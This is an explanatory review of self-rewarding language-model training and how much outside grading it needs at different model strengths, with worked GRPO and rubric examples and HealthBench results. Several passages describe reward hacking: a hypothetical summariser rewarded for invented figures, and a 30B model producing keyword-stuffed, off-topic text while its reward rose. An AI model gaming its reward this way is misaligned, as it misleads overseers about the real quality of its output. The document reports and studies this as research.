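# How much external grading self-rewarding language models need, and how it depends on model capability

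## How a language model can grade its own training

A self-rewarding language model learns from scores that it gives to its own answers. After training a language model on a large body of text, developers commonly improve it further by having it attempt questions and reinforcing the better attempts. The grader that picks out the better attempts is often a person, a program with an answer key, or a stronger model. In self-rewarding training, it is the model being trained or a copy of it. This is appealing mostly because expert grading is slow and expensive, and hardly anyone is qualified to grade some questions. However, a model that gets a question wrong may also mark its wrong answer right. Researchers have therefore tried to find out how much external grading this training needs, and whether a stronger model needs less.

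One model can both write answers and score them. The *policy* is the model being trained, in its role as the writer of answers. The *grader* is whatever scores those answers. *External grading* is any information about the quality of answers that does not come from the policy, such as correct answers, an expert's criteria, or the scores of a stronger model (a *teacher*).

The idea of a language model grading its own training comes from reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model does work that human annotators used to do. In Constitutional AI, an early example from 2022, people wrote a list of principles and language models generated the training data from it (Ye and Benton, 2026, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*). The first models called "self-rewarding" appeared in 2024 and judged their own answers.

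### From scores to a changed model

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment and drawing one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question yields different answers on different tries. Reinforcement learning uses this variety. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes a basic version in which the developer samples several answers to a question from the current model, evaluates each one, turns the evaluations into weights, and fine-tunes the model on its own answers according to those weights. This makes answers with high weights more probable. The developer then repeats the process with the updated model.

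Several well-known training methods fit this description. The paper shows that, when answers are graded right or wrong, these methods all raise some increasing function of the probability that a sampled answer is labeled "correct". Correctness affects training only through this label, so a developer who lets the policy assign the labels changes the training objective, even if the rest of the code stays the same.

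Most of the recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each answer with the others in its group. If the policy writes $G$ answers to a question and the grader gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less so.

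Suppose four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.5, and their differences from it are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The squared differences average 0.05 (dividing by the number of answers, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does), so the standard deviation is about 0.224. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

A lenient grader that adds 0.2 to every score leaves all four advantages unchanged, so uniform leniency does no harm. But if the grader mistakenly gives the worst answer 1.0 instead of 0.2, the advantages become 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 and 1.34. The worst answer now gets the strongest reinforcement, and training discourages the second-best answer when it should encourage it. GRPO therefore needs a grader that puts the answers within each group in the right order, with roughly the right spacing. The scores also need to differ,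 because if all the answers get the same score, the advantages are zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the training signal disappears.

Implementations of GRPO vary. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, leave out the division by the standard deviation, because dividing by it biases training according to question difficulty. The original GRPO also penalizes drift away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the policy, but *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations drop this penalty. Dropping it matters when the grader is fallible, because such a penalty keeps the policy from drifting toward kinds of answer on which the grader is no longer accurate (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

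Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers instead of scores. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Basic DPO uses pairs collected before training starts, whereas GRPO keeps sampling new answers from the model being trained as it changes.

### Ways for a model to mark its own work

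The most familiar way is for the model to write a judgement. It reads the question and the answer, writes a justification, and ends with a mark, which a program extracts from the text. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this method with marks from 1 to 10. It also tried knock-out tournaments, in which the model compares answers two at a time until one is left.

Rentschler and Roberts use a second method, in which the grader doesn't write out a judgment. They append a question such as "Is the answer correct?" to the finished answer and compute the probability that the grader's next word would be "Yes". The reward is the logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about −0.11 and 0.5 gives about −0.69. This is quick, and it separates answers that would tie on a ten-point scale. The grader can be *live*, meaning it is the policy with its current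 parameters and changes during training, or *frozen*, meaning it is a snapshot from before training.

Rubrics break the judgement into small pieces. A rubric is a list of criteria with points, written for one question. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (a group at Ant Group under Zhiling Ye, not the Christine Ye who wrote with Benton), have the policy decide, criterion by criterion, whether an answer meets it. The score is

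$$S = \frac{\text{points of all criteria met}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}$$

cut off below 0 and above 1. Take an invented rubric for a question about a baby's fever: 5 points for advising urgent care if the child is under three months old, 3 for asking how high the temperature is, 2 for plain language, and minus 4 for suggesting aspirin. An answer that earns the first two but suggests aspirin, in heavy jargon, scores (5 + 3 − 4)/10 = 0.4. The policy is still the grader, but all it has to establish is whether a text does some particular thing. The knowledge of what a good answer contains came in with the rubric.

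Finally, a model can score itself by agreement. If five of its eight attempts at a problem end in 12, then 12 becomes a *pseudo-label*, a stand-in for the correct answer, and those five attempts earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) groups this majority vote with rewards for confidence, which are higher when the model spreads its probability over fewer possible next words. Voting needs final answers that a program can compare, so it is often used in mathematics but is of little use for essays. The reward measures only how common an answer is among the model's attempts, so when the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the error.

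### Why checking might be easier than producing

The standard explanation for how a model can learn from grading its own answers is that recognising a good answer is easier than finding one. He et al. use Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 304 from 50, 7, 6 and 4 takes some trial and error, but checking that (50 − 6) × 7 − 4 = 304 takes only three arithmetic steps. A model that finds the solution once in twenty tries may still recognise it every time, and training on those grades can then make the correct solution its usual answer.

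In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this difference a generation-verification gap and point out that the term covers several phenomena. Countdown is a *computational* case, like computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. A *factual* gap is like picking a name from a list when you could not have recalled it unprompted. In an *aesthetic* gap, a model prefers a stronger model's prose to its own but cannot write like it, and there is no agreed way to measure whose judgment is right.

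They tested the factual case by training eight open models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tracking whether the models could produce and confirm each fact. In all four model families, the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, so self-checking could help during part of training. With too little exposure to a fact, the models could do neither, and with enough exposure most could do both, so the gap existed only in between. The researchers also replaced facts with new versions. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but kept confirming the old one as well. A grader that did this would pass both answers, and under GRPO equal scores provide no training signal.

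Research on language models as judges has found other weaknesses. According to earlier work reviewed in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference answer. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that judges recognise and favour their own writing. Consistency is also poor evidence of accuracy, since in an experiment the same paper describes, two small judges gave highly repeatable marks that correlated only weakly with those of human raters.

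It is unclear how much the favouritism matters in self-rewarding training. The policy writes every answer in a GRPO group, so a flat bonus for its own writing would cancel out, as the lenient grader's 0.2 did. But later studies tie the preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, so the bonus would favour the most typical answer in the group over an unusual one that happens to be right. A model can also be too weak to benefit from grading itself. Song and colleagues found that their smallest models gained nothing from checking their own answers, although they could solve some of the problems.

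### Reward hacking

Training pushes the policy toward outputs that the grader overrates, so the grader's errors do not average out. *Reward hacking* occurs when the policy exploits these errors and the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

Suppose a model summarises news reports, marks its own summaries out of ten, and tends to give higher marks to summaries with precise figures. If it writes a summary with an invented percentage and that summary scores above the group average, the update makes invented percentages a little more likely. After some hundreds of updates, the average mark might rise from 6 to 9 while the share of summaries free of false statements falls from 90 per cent to 60. Someone who looked only at the marks would not suspect a problem, and would have to compare the summaries with the reports to find it.

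Ye and Benton, who call the problem over-optimization, found the damage hard to reverse. Researchers use the term *collapse* when the fall in performance lasts, often with repetitive, very short or formulaic output.

### What counts as outside help, and how to count it

One remedy is to supply correct answers, or *ground-truth labels*, for some of the questions. Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer into the grader's prompt on 1 or 10 per cent of the training questions. The policy still did the grading, but on those questions it only had to compare two numbers.

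Ye and colleagues trained on 4,000 items from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI published, each with a rubric written by physicians. They also trained the policy to grade, using 1,000 samples in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, had judged whether a response met a criterion. Once teacher scores like these have improved the grader, it can mark any number of new answers without the teacher. Ye and Benton gave their grader the teacher's written reasoning along with the score.

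External grading can also be used only to decide when to stop training, not as part of the reward. In one set of Ye and Benton's experiments, the policy trained against its own model's scores for 50 steps at a time, after which an expert (played by a stronger Claude model) graded 100 fresh answers. If the expert's scores had dropped markedly, training halted until the grader had new instructions. Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping at the right moment also avoids collapse in their setting, but they choose that moment by accuracy on validation questions, which requires an answer key. A run that uses no labels in its reward can therefore still need them to choose which version of the model to keep.

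There is no single unit for measuring external grading. The share of questions with labels suits mathematics, where a label may be one number from the back of a textbook. Ye and Benton instead count expert-graded samples, but the total depends on which steps are included. Their method for writing a rubric uses ten graded samples, while choosing among candidate rubrics in the story-writing experiment took another 800, and each spot check took a further 100.

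For the medical training of Ye and colleagues, different measures of external input give opposite results. In the version without GPT-4.1's samples, nobody outside graded any answers for the reward, but every question had expert material. The rubrics average 11 criteria per question, or about 44,000 in total. With four answers to each question and ten passes through the data, the policy applied them roughly 1.8 million times. Nobody had to pay an expert for this grading, but it relied entirely on criteria that experts had already written.

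Expert hours would be the best measure of external grading, but papers on training seldom report them. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from a neighbouring field, reports more than 2,800 hours of human labour for a benchmark of 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria. That is about 28 hours per question and a little over one hour per criterion, including the time spent writing and reviewing the questions. Medical rubrics may well be quicker to write, but even at a quarter of that time per criterion, 44,000 criteria would take nearly 12,000 hours.

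## The first self-rewarding models and the human data they started from

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta and New York University wanted to remove a limit on how good a grader could become. Developers usually trained a grader on human preferences and then froze it, so its accuracy depended on the amount and quality of the human labels. If the model being trained (the policy) also did the grading, its answers and its grading might improve together. The researchers tried this on one large model, starting with a modest amount of human data, called the *seed*. The seed data improved the model's grading more than self-rewarding did.

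### Training Llama 2 70B on its own marks

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" started from Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter Meta model trained only to continue text. Such a model doesn't reliably answer questions or grade answers, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of both. The examples came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote several responses to a prompt and ranked them.

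The seed data contained 3,200 prompts for training the model to answer, each with a top-ranked human response, and 1,630 examples for training it to judge. Each judging example pairs a question and a response with a short justification and a score out of 5. Open Assistant has rankings but no justifications or scores, so Yuan and colleagues trained the model on the answering examples and then had it write the justifications and scores. They kept a judgement only if its scores put the responses in the same order as the human ranking.

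The judging prompt tells the model to score a response by adding up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organised, and being of expert quality. With this prompt, the model trained only on the answering examples agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs of responses. It agreed on only 26.6% when an older prompt asked it to pick one of five described quality levels.

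Training then ran in a loop:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored every answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The best and worst answers formed a preference pair, unless their scores tied.
5. The model trained on the pairs with DPO, and the loop started again with the updated model.

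The model needed the worst answers as well as the best ones to improve. When the researchers fine-tuned it on 11,254 answers with perfect marks and left out the worst ones, it did not improve.

Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is supervised training on the seed data. Self-rewarding began in the second iteration, with 3,964 preference pairs, and continued in the third, with 6,942.

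"Self-Rewarding Language Models" measured progress on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.94% of comparisons after the seed training, 15.38% after one round of self-rewarding and 20.44% after two. The final score was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.19%) and an earlier version of GPT-4 (15.76%).

Longer answers may explain part of this gain. The average answer grew to 2.3 times its original length over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that judges tend to rate longer answers higher. Human judges also preferred the later models in blind comparisons, but the comparisons covered only 50 prompts and the judges were the authors. The win rate did not improve in mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their training mainly taught the model to make better use of what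 it already knew.

### What the human data contributed

To see whether the grader improved too, the researchers compared its scores with human rankings that they had held back from training. Agreement on pairs of responses went as follows:

| Stage of training | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|
| Answering examples only | 65.1% |
| Answering and judging examples | 78.7% |
| After one round of self-rewarding | 80.4% |
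| After two rounds | 81.7% |

The 1,630 judging examples added 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding together added 3.0. The self-rewarding gains required no new judging examples, but they are small for a test set of 541 examples, and chance could account for some of them. Other measures were mixed in the last round. The correlation with human rankings rose slightly, but the model matched the exact human ranking of all the responses to a prompt no more often than before (14.3% of the time), and the responses it gave full marks were slightly less likely to be the ones people ranked highest.

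Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop without the judging examples. The model often failed to give a score in the required format, and when it did, the score was usually 4. Most answers therefore tied, and the two rounds produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs. The model still improved somewhat, but it ended far behind the one trained with the judging examples.

The external grading was limited to the 4,830 seed examples, all written or selected with the help of human rankings. Starting from these, the model produced 10,906 preference pairs using more than 130,000 of its own scores, and no person checked any of them.

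Claude 2 was the one other source of outside grading. Every 200 training steps, it compared the model's new and previous answers on 253 validation prompts, and the researchers used the results to decide when to stop training. Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the prompts, had been trained on over a million human annotations, but it did not grade any answers.

Some later self-rewarding models first learned to grade from example judgements written by a teacher model. For the self-rewarding baseline in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the examples, and the researchers kept only those that gave the higher score to the answer labelled as better in a pair.

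### Smaller models

Yuan and colleagues left open whether weaker models could do the same. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CREAM*, mainly on two small Meta models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and the newer Llama 3 (8 billion). Their seed data had about 3,400 human-annotated examples of answering and none of judging. They measured accuracy on five benchmarks with known answers, covering school science, everyday social situations and grade-school mathematics.

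Written judgements failed at this size. When Llama 3 8B marked its own answers with a prompt, its average accuracy fell from 80.24% to 77.62% in one round. Wang and colleagues therefore used a reward that needs no written judgement:

$$r(x, y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_t(y \mid x)$ is the current model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the initial model's. An answer scores well if training so far has made it more likely. (*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers formal guarantees for repeated training on a related reward, the current model's log-probability alone.) The danger is that if one round makes a bad answer more likely, the next round rewards that answer for having become more likely.

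Wang and colleagues call this accumulating bias and attribute it to overconfidence. The method forces the model to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good, then trains on that choice as if it were certain. In plain self-rewarding with Llama 3, successive versions of the model ordered 39% of answer pairs the same way after the first round and 46% after the second, both below the 50% expected by chance.

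Their remedy is to trust the rankings only as far as successive versions agree. The current model and its predecessor each rank five answers to a question, which gives ten pairs to compare. If they agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, the consistency rate $C$ is 0.8. After averaging $C$ over all the questions, the researchers train on

$$C \cdot L(\text{best} \succ \text{worst}) + (1 - C) \cdot L(\text{worst} \succ \text{best})$$

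where $L$ is the DPO loss for the preference in brackets. At $C = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. At $C = 0.5$ it pushes the model to treat the two answers alike, so a ranking no steadier than a coin flip teaches no preference.

In a comparison version with external grading, a separate reward model ranked the answers with help from the benchmarks' correct answers. The table gives average accuracy after two rounds.

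| Model | Before self-rewarding | Plain self-rewarding | With consistency term | External grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.35 | 40.08 | 50.51 | 59.35 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.41 | 49.33 | 57.46 | not run |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.24 | 80.71 | 83.37 | 82.12 |

External grading helped the weaker model far more. Llama 2 7B scored 19 points higher with it than with plain self-rewarding, while Llama 3 8B scored only 1.4 points higher. The consistency term closed the whole gap for Llama 3 but only about half of it for Llama 2. In another test, the researchers measured consistency against the external reward model instead of the model's predecessor. After one round, this raised Llama 2's average by 1.3 points but made no real difference to Llama 3.

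This fits the idea that stronger models need less outside help, if strength means accuracy and not size: the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fared much better than the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. But Llama 3 started at 80%, so it had less room to gain from any grader. Low initial accuracy also doesn't by itself make self-rewarding fail. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Llama 3 8B that had not been through Meta's chat training, its accuracy was only 34.52% after seed training, yet plain self-rewarding raised it slightly, to 35.55%, and adding the consistency term raised it to 42.67%.

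Much of the apparent difference between self-rewarding's success at 70 billion parameters and its failure at 7 billion comes from the two studies' use of different tests. Yuan and colleagues also report the 70B model's results on the five benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used. Its average on those fell from 61.3% to 58.2% over its two rounds of self-rewarding, while its AlpacaEval win rate doubled. Some decline is unsurprising, since its training prompts were general requests and not benchmark questions.

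*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) describes another way to get more from a small amount of human data. It trains a separate reward model on the human labels. The reward model then labels more data, retrains on the labels it is most confident about, and repeats this until no more data passes the confidence filter. The policy trains against the reward model only after this process ends. The filter removes doubtful labels, as the consistency term does, but neither can catch an error that the grader makes confidently every time.

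### Self-rewarding without a seed

A newer small model has done well without any seed data. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, using only prompts. The model writes four answers to each prompt and compares every pair four times, which makes 24 judgements. An answer's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. Each judgement also earns a reward, +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. A version of GRPO uses both kinds of reward to train the model as writer and judge at once.

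The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 52.37% to 59.90%, while the average answer length barely changed. The much larger Qwen3-32B scored 62.16%. The gains appeared within 48 training steps. Ou and colleagues report similar improvements for Qwen3-1.7B, which is smaller than any model Wang and colleagues tested.

This is strong evidence against a simple rule that small models need outside grading, but the method of self-rewarding still matters. Ou and colleagues also ran the method of Yuan and colleagues, without its seed, on Qwen3-8B, and the win rate fell to 51.29%, just below the starting point. Their own method lost most of its gain when they stopped rewarding the judgements (54.50%) or stopped swapping the order of the answers in half of the comparisons (54.01%). Without the swap, the judge began to favour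 whichever answer came second.

The researchers supplied no grades, but they knew that language models acting as graders favour long answers and answers in certain positions, and they built in a correction for each bias. To control length, they counted only comparisons between answers of similar length, and gave more credit to a winner that was shorter than the loser. When they removed the length correction from the summarisation training, the average output grew from about 600 tokens (words or word fragments) to more than 1,000. An unanticipated bias would have had no correction, and the reward for consistent judgements would not expose it.

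Qwen3-8B was also far stronger than its size suggests. Before any self-rewarding, it won 55.07% of comparisons without length control, the measure Yuan and colleagues reported, while their finished Llama 2 70B won 20.44%. Qwen3-8B's developer had already trained it as an assistant, so it probably started with some of what seed data would teach. The description "no external signal" covers only SERL's 48 steps, not this earlier training.

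*Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) calls training from prompts alone "zero-label" and points out that many methods for self-improving models still rely on demonstrations, labels, feedback from an environment or programs that check answers.

### How many rounds help

Yuan and colleagues stopped while their model was still improving, though they expected the improvement to level off. Wang and colleagues continued for five rounds with Llama 3 8B. The longest run on a larger model is in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026), where models wrote the rubrics for their own training.

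In their method, the model searches a collection of documents for facts about a question and turns them into a rubric of about ten criteria. A judge model, which the paper does not name, checks each answer against the criteria, and the first model trains on the scores with GRPO. The improved model then writes the rubrics for the next round. The method is only partly self-rewarding, because a designated judge applies the criteria and the documents add outside knowledge. One first-round rubric, for a question on preventing strokes, wrongly rewarded answers that recommended overlapping two kinds of blood thinner. The second-round rubric no longer contained the error.

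The table shows scores after each round. The scores for Wang and colleagues are average accuracy on their five benchmarks, and those for Mei and colleagues are averages over three tests of research and search tasks, so only the trends are comparable.

| Model and method | Source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, plain | Wang and colleagues | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
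| Llama 3 8B, consistency term | Wang and colleagues | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, own rubrics | Mei and colleagues | 48.7 | 49.0 | 49.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B, own rubrics | Mei and colleagues | 50.4 | 51.2 | 49.2 | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, own rubrics | Mei and colleagues | 50.8 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 22.7 | failed |

In all of these runs, almost all the benefit came within three rounds. The consistency term delayed the peak and made the decline after it much gentler. Larger models did not keep improving for more rounds. In round three the 8B model was still improving slightly, while the 14B model had started to decline and the 30B model had stalled. (Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each word.) Mei and colleagues report test scores past round three only for the 30B model, which they kept training as a stress test. But they also plot a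 fourth round for what appears to be the 8B model, and that training collapsed too, with the reward falling and the policy drifting far from its reference model late in the round.

The two larger models failed in different ways. In the 14B model, the training reward fell along with the test scores, and Mei and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its capacity. The 30B model is a clear case of reward hacking. Its average reward rose from 0.38 in round two to 0.50 and then 0.66, while its test average fell from 51.3 to 22.7. By round four it was writing fluent text that was mostly unrelated to the question but used the format and keywords that scored well. In round five, its four answers to each prompt became nearly identical, so their scores tied and gave GRPO no training signal.

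Outside help had mixed effects. For Qwen3-8B, Mei and colleagues compared the model's own rubrics with rubrics that GPT-5 wrote. On the research tasks, the model averaged 51.3 after one round with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.4 after three rounds with its own. On three multiple-choice exams in science and general knowledge, its own rubrics gave the higher score, 73.0 after three rounds compared with 69.7 for GPT-5's.

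Mei and colleagues propose a warning sign of collapse that needs no outside grading, which is the share of answers that score either 0 or almost 1. In the 30B model, this share rose from 5% in round two to 20% in round three, one round before the collapse. They recommend stopping when the share exceeds 15% and has more than doubled since the previous round. They report that this rule would have stopped both larger models after round three, but by their own figures the 14B model's share rose 2.4-fold from 2.6% to about 6%, well under the 15% threshold. The rule therefore succeeds only on the 30B run, which it was designed to explain.

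## Medical answers: the same method on a smaller and a larger model

The models in the previous section differed in age, training method and earlier training as well as in strength, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Ye and colleagues (September 2025) kept more of these factors fixed by using one self-rewarding method on two models from the same family, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They then gave both models the same small amount of grading from GPT-4.1. The extra grading improved the smaller model's medical answers and made the larger model's worse.

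The paper concludes that the larger model already graded well enough to train itself. This is the most direct evidence that stronger models need less outside grading. However, it comes from only a few runs, and both models relied on rubrics written by physicians.

### HealthBench and its test of graders

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message for a model to answer. Its physician-written rubrics assess qualities such as accuracy, completeness, communication and context awareness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. In the original set-up, GPT-4.1 grades answers against the rubrics. Ye and colleagues trained their models on 4,000 of the conversations and tested them on the other 1,000, a difficult subset called HealthBench Hard.

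HealthBench also includes a test of the graders themselves. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trains open medical models, describes the test as 29,511 judgements of whether an answer meets a criterion, each labelled by two to five physicians. A grader's score is its *macro-F1*, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) defines as the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" is high only if the grader finds most of the criteria that physicians marked as met and rarely marks others as met.

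Averaging the two scores penalizes a grader that always gives the same verdict. If physicians mark 70% of criteria as met, a grader that marks every criterion as met is right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41, below the roughly 0.48 expected from flipping a coin.

| Grader | Macro-F1 against physicians |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.709 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.693 |
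| Physicians, against one another | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.627 |

The figures for Gemma and the physicians come from *MeditronFO*, and the rest come from Ye and colleagues. Before any training, Qwen3-32B predicted a physician's verdict about as well as another physician would, while Qwen3-8B did clearly worse.

Physicians disagree a good deal even when they use the same rubric. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians judged the same answers against the same criteria in 78 cases. Their total scores for an answer differed by 0.235 on average, where a perfect answer scores 1.

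The test of graders covers only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, but rubrics also contain criteria specific to one conversation. *MeditronFO* found Gemma-4-31B stricter than GPT-4.1 on the general criteria but more lenient on the specific ones.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

The reward is the points an answer earns, less any penalties, as a share of the positive points available, and it stays between 0 and 1. One of Ye and colleagues' examples is a question from a French speaker with no doctor nearby, who asks how often a tetanus booster is due. The rubric has three criteria:

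- 8 points for clarifying where in the world the user is, since recommendations vary
- minus 6 for stating the rule on boosters after an injury without naming the country where it applies
- minus 8 for recommending a booster every three to five years

The original Qwen3-32B stated the injury rule without saying which country it applied to, and never asked where the user was. Its raw score was −6/8 = −0.75, which became 0. After training, the model asked for the user's country and avoided both faults, so it scored 8/8 = 1.

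Because training rewards are cut off at 0, the policy learns nothing from a further penalty once an answer's score is 0 or below. In another example, someone asks in Italian how fertility treatment differs between Italy and the United States. The only positive criterion is worth 5 points, and neither the original nor the trained model meets it. Both lose 3 points for discussing legal differences, and the trained model loses 5 more for a table too wide for a small screen. Their raw scores are −0.6 and −1.6, but as training rewards both would be 0. HealthBench does not cut off the scores of single conversations, so the table would still lower the trained model's test score.

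### The larger model grades itself

Ye and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the ideal answers that HealthBench supplies for most of its conversations. The model's score on HealthBench Hard, as graded by Kimi-K2-Instruct, fell from 0.199 to almost zero. They think this was partly because the examples lacked written reasoning.

Reinforcement learning with the rubrics worked far better. Qwen3-32B started at 0.147, as scored by GPT-4.1. The score rose to 0.446 when a frozen copy of the model graded the answers, and to 0.486 when the model being trained graded its own. A third run, with more randomness in the grader's judgements, reached 0.500. Grading skill hardly depends on this randomness, so the difference between the last two scores may be chance. *MeditronFO* reports a 95% interval of about ±0.02 around one model's score on HealthBench Hard, which gives a sense of the noise.

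The live grader changed during training but did not become lenient or careless. Its agreement with physicians rose as the answers grew longer, and Ye and colleagues describe a virtuous circle in which better grading leads to better answers. The policy trained with the frozen copy as its grader also graded slightly better afterwards (0.675, up from 0.670), although nothing in its training rewarded grading. If the live grader improved that little, better grading is unlikely to explain all of its advantage over the frozen copy.

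The live grader also saved computing power. The frozen copy needed 32 extra GPUs, and the policy had to wait for its scores, so training steps were 25 to 35% shorter with the live grader.

The run completed ten passes through the 4,000 questions without collapsing. Mei and colleagues' 30B model collapsed in its fourth round, but it was rewriting its own rubrics. Here the physicians' criteria stayed fixed, and the policy could influence only the verdicts on whether answers met them.

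The trained model scored higher than the original on 82.5% of the test questions, with the largest gains in completeness and context awareness. Its writing became less concise, less clear and less readable. Its answer to the tetanus question has fifteen numbered sections and four summaries of its advice.

### The comparison with GPT-5

Ye and colleagues point out that their model's score of 0.500 beats GPT-5's 0.462. The comparison isn't fair, because their model was trained on 4,000 conversations from the same benchmark, with the same kind of rubrics. Answer length also complicates it, because a longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. OpenAI now adjusts its scores for length.

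OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports adjusted HealthBench Hard scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, of 36.6 for GPT-6 Astra, 33.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5 for GPT-5.5. Astra's unadjusted score is 34.2, well below the 46.2 that GPT-5 reached in 2025. The lower score does not mean Astra is a worse medical adviser than GPT-5, because Astra's answers average only about 1,700 characters and OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling for the strongest models. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer test for clinicians' questions, on which Astra clearly outscores its predecessors.

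OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that the length adjustment comes from running several OpenAI models at different levels of wordiness. On HealthBench Hard, an answer loses 3.92 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so one of 4,500 characters would lose 19.6 points. The adjustment may not apply exactly to Qwen3-32B, but long answers probably raised the model's unadjusted score of 50.0. The score shows that self-grading with rubrics taught the model to satisfy rubrics much better, but not that it became a better medical adviser than GPT-5.

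### Adding a thousand judgements from GPT-4.1

To test whether a better grader would help, Ye and colleagues used their 1,000 GPT-4.1 judgements from earlier evaluations. The policy judged whether a response met a criterion and earned a reward if its verdict matched GPT-4.1's.

They first trained both models on these judgements alone, which improved their grading. Then they mixed the judgements with the 4,000 rubric questions. Each training step still used 32 rubric questions, plus 8 of GPT-4.1's judgements, so the policy practised answering and grading together.

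| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Grading skill before training | 0.627 | 0.670 |
| Grading skill after GPT-4.1's judgements alone | 0.651 | 0.684 |
| HealthBench Hard without the judgements | 0.354 | – |
| HealthBench Hard with the judgements added | 0.380 | lower than without |

The original Qwen3-32B scored the answers in the last two rows. Ye and colleagues show the larger model's drop only in a graph, and they do not say which 8B model scored 0.354. It was probably the one trained only on its own grades, since even the untrained 32B model gets only 0.288 from this scorer.

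Mixing in the judgements improved both models' grading further. The smaller model's grading kept improving during the mixed training, while the larger model's showed signs of overfitting. But the smaller model was otherwise less stable. After roughly 600 steps, it began to repeat itself and the training crashed. At 40 items per step, this was a little under five passes through the data, so the 0.380 figure presumably comes from a version saved before the crash.

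Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the larger model already graded well enough to train itself, so it had little to gain, and that the second task interfered with learning to answer. They recommend training stronger models on the rubrics alone.

### Did the larger model already grade well enough?

The grading scores fit this explanation. Even after learning from GPT-4.1, Qwen3-8B graded less accurately (0.651) than the untrained Qwen3-32B (0.670). If a grader becomes good enough for self-training at roughly the level of agreement between physicians, only the larger model had reached that level.

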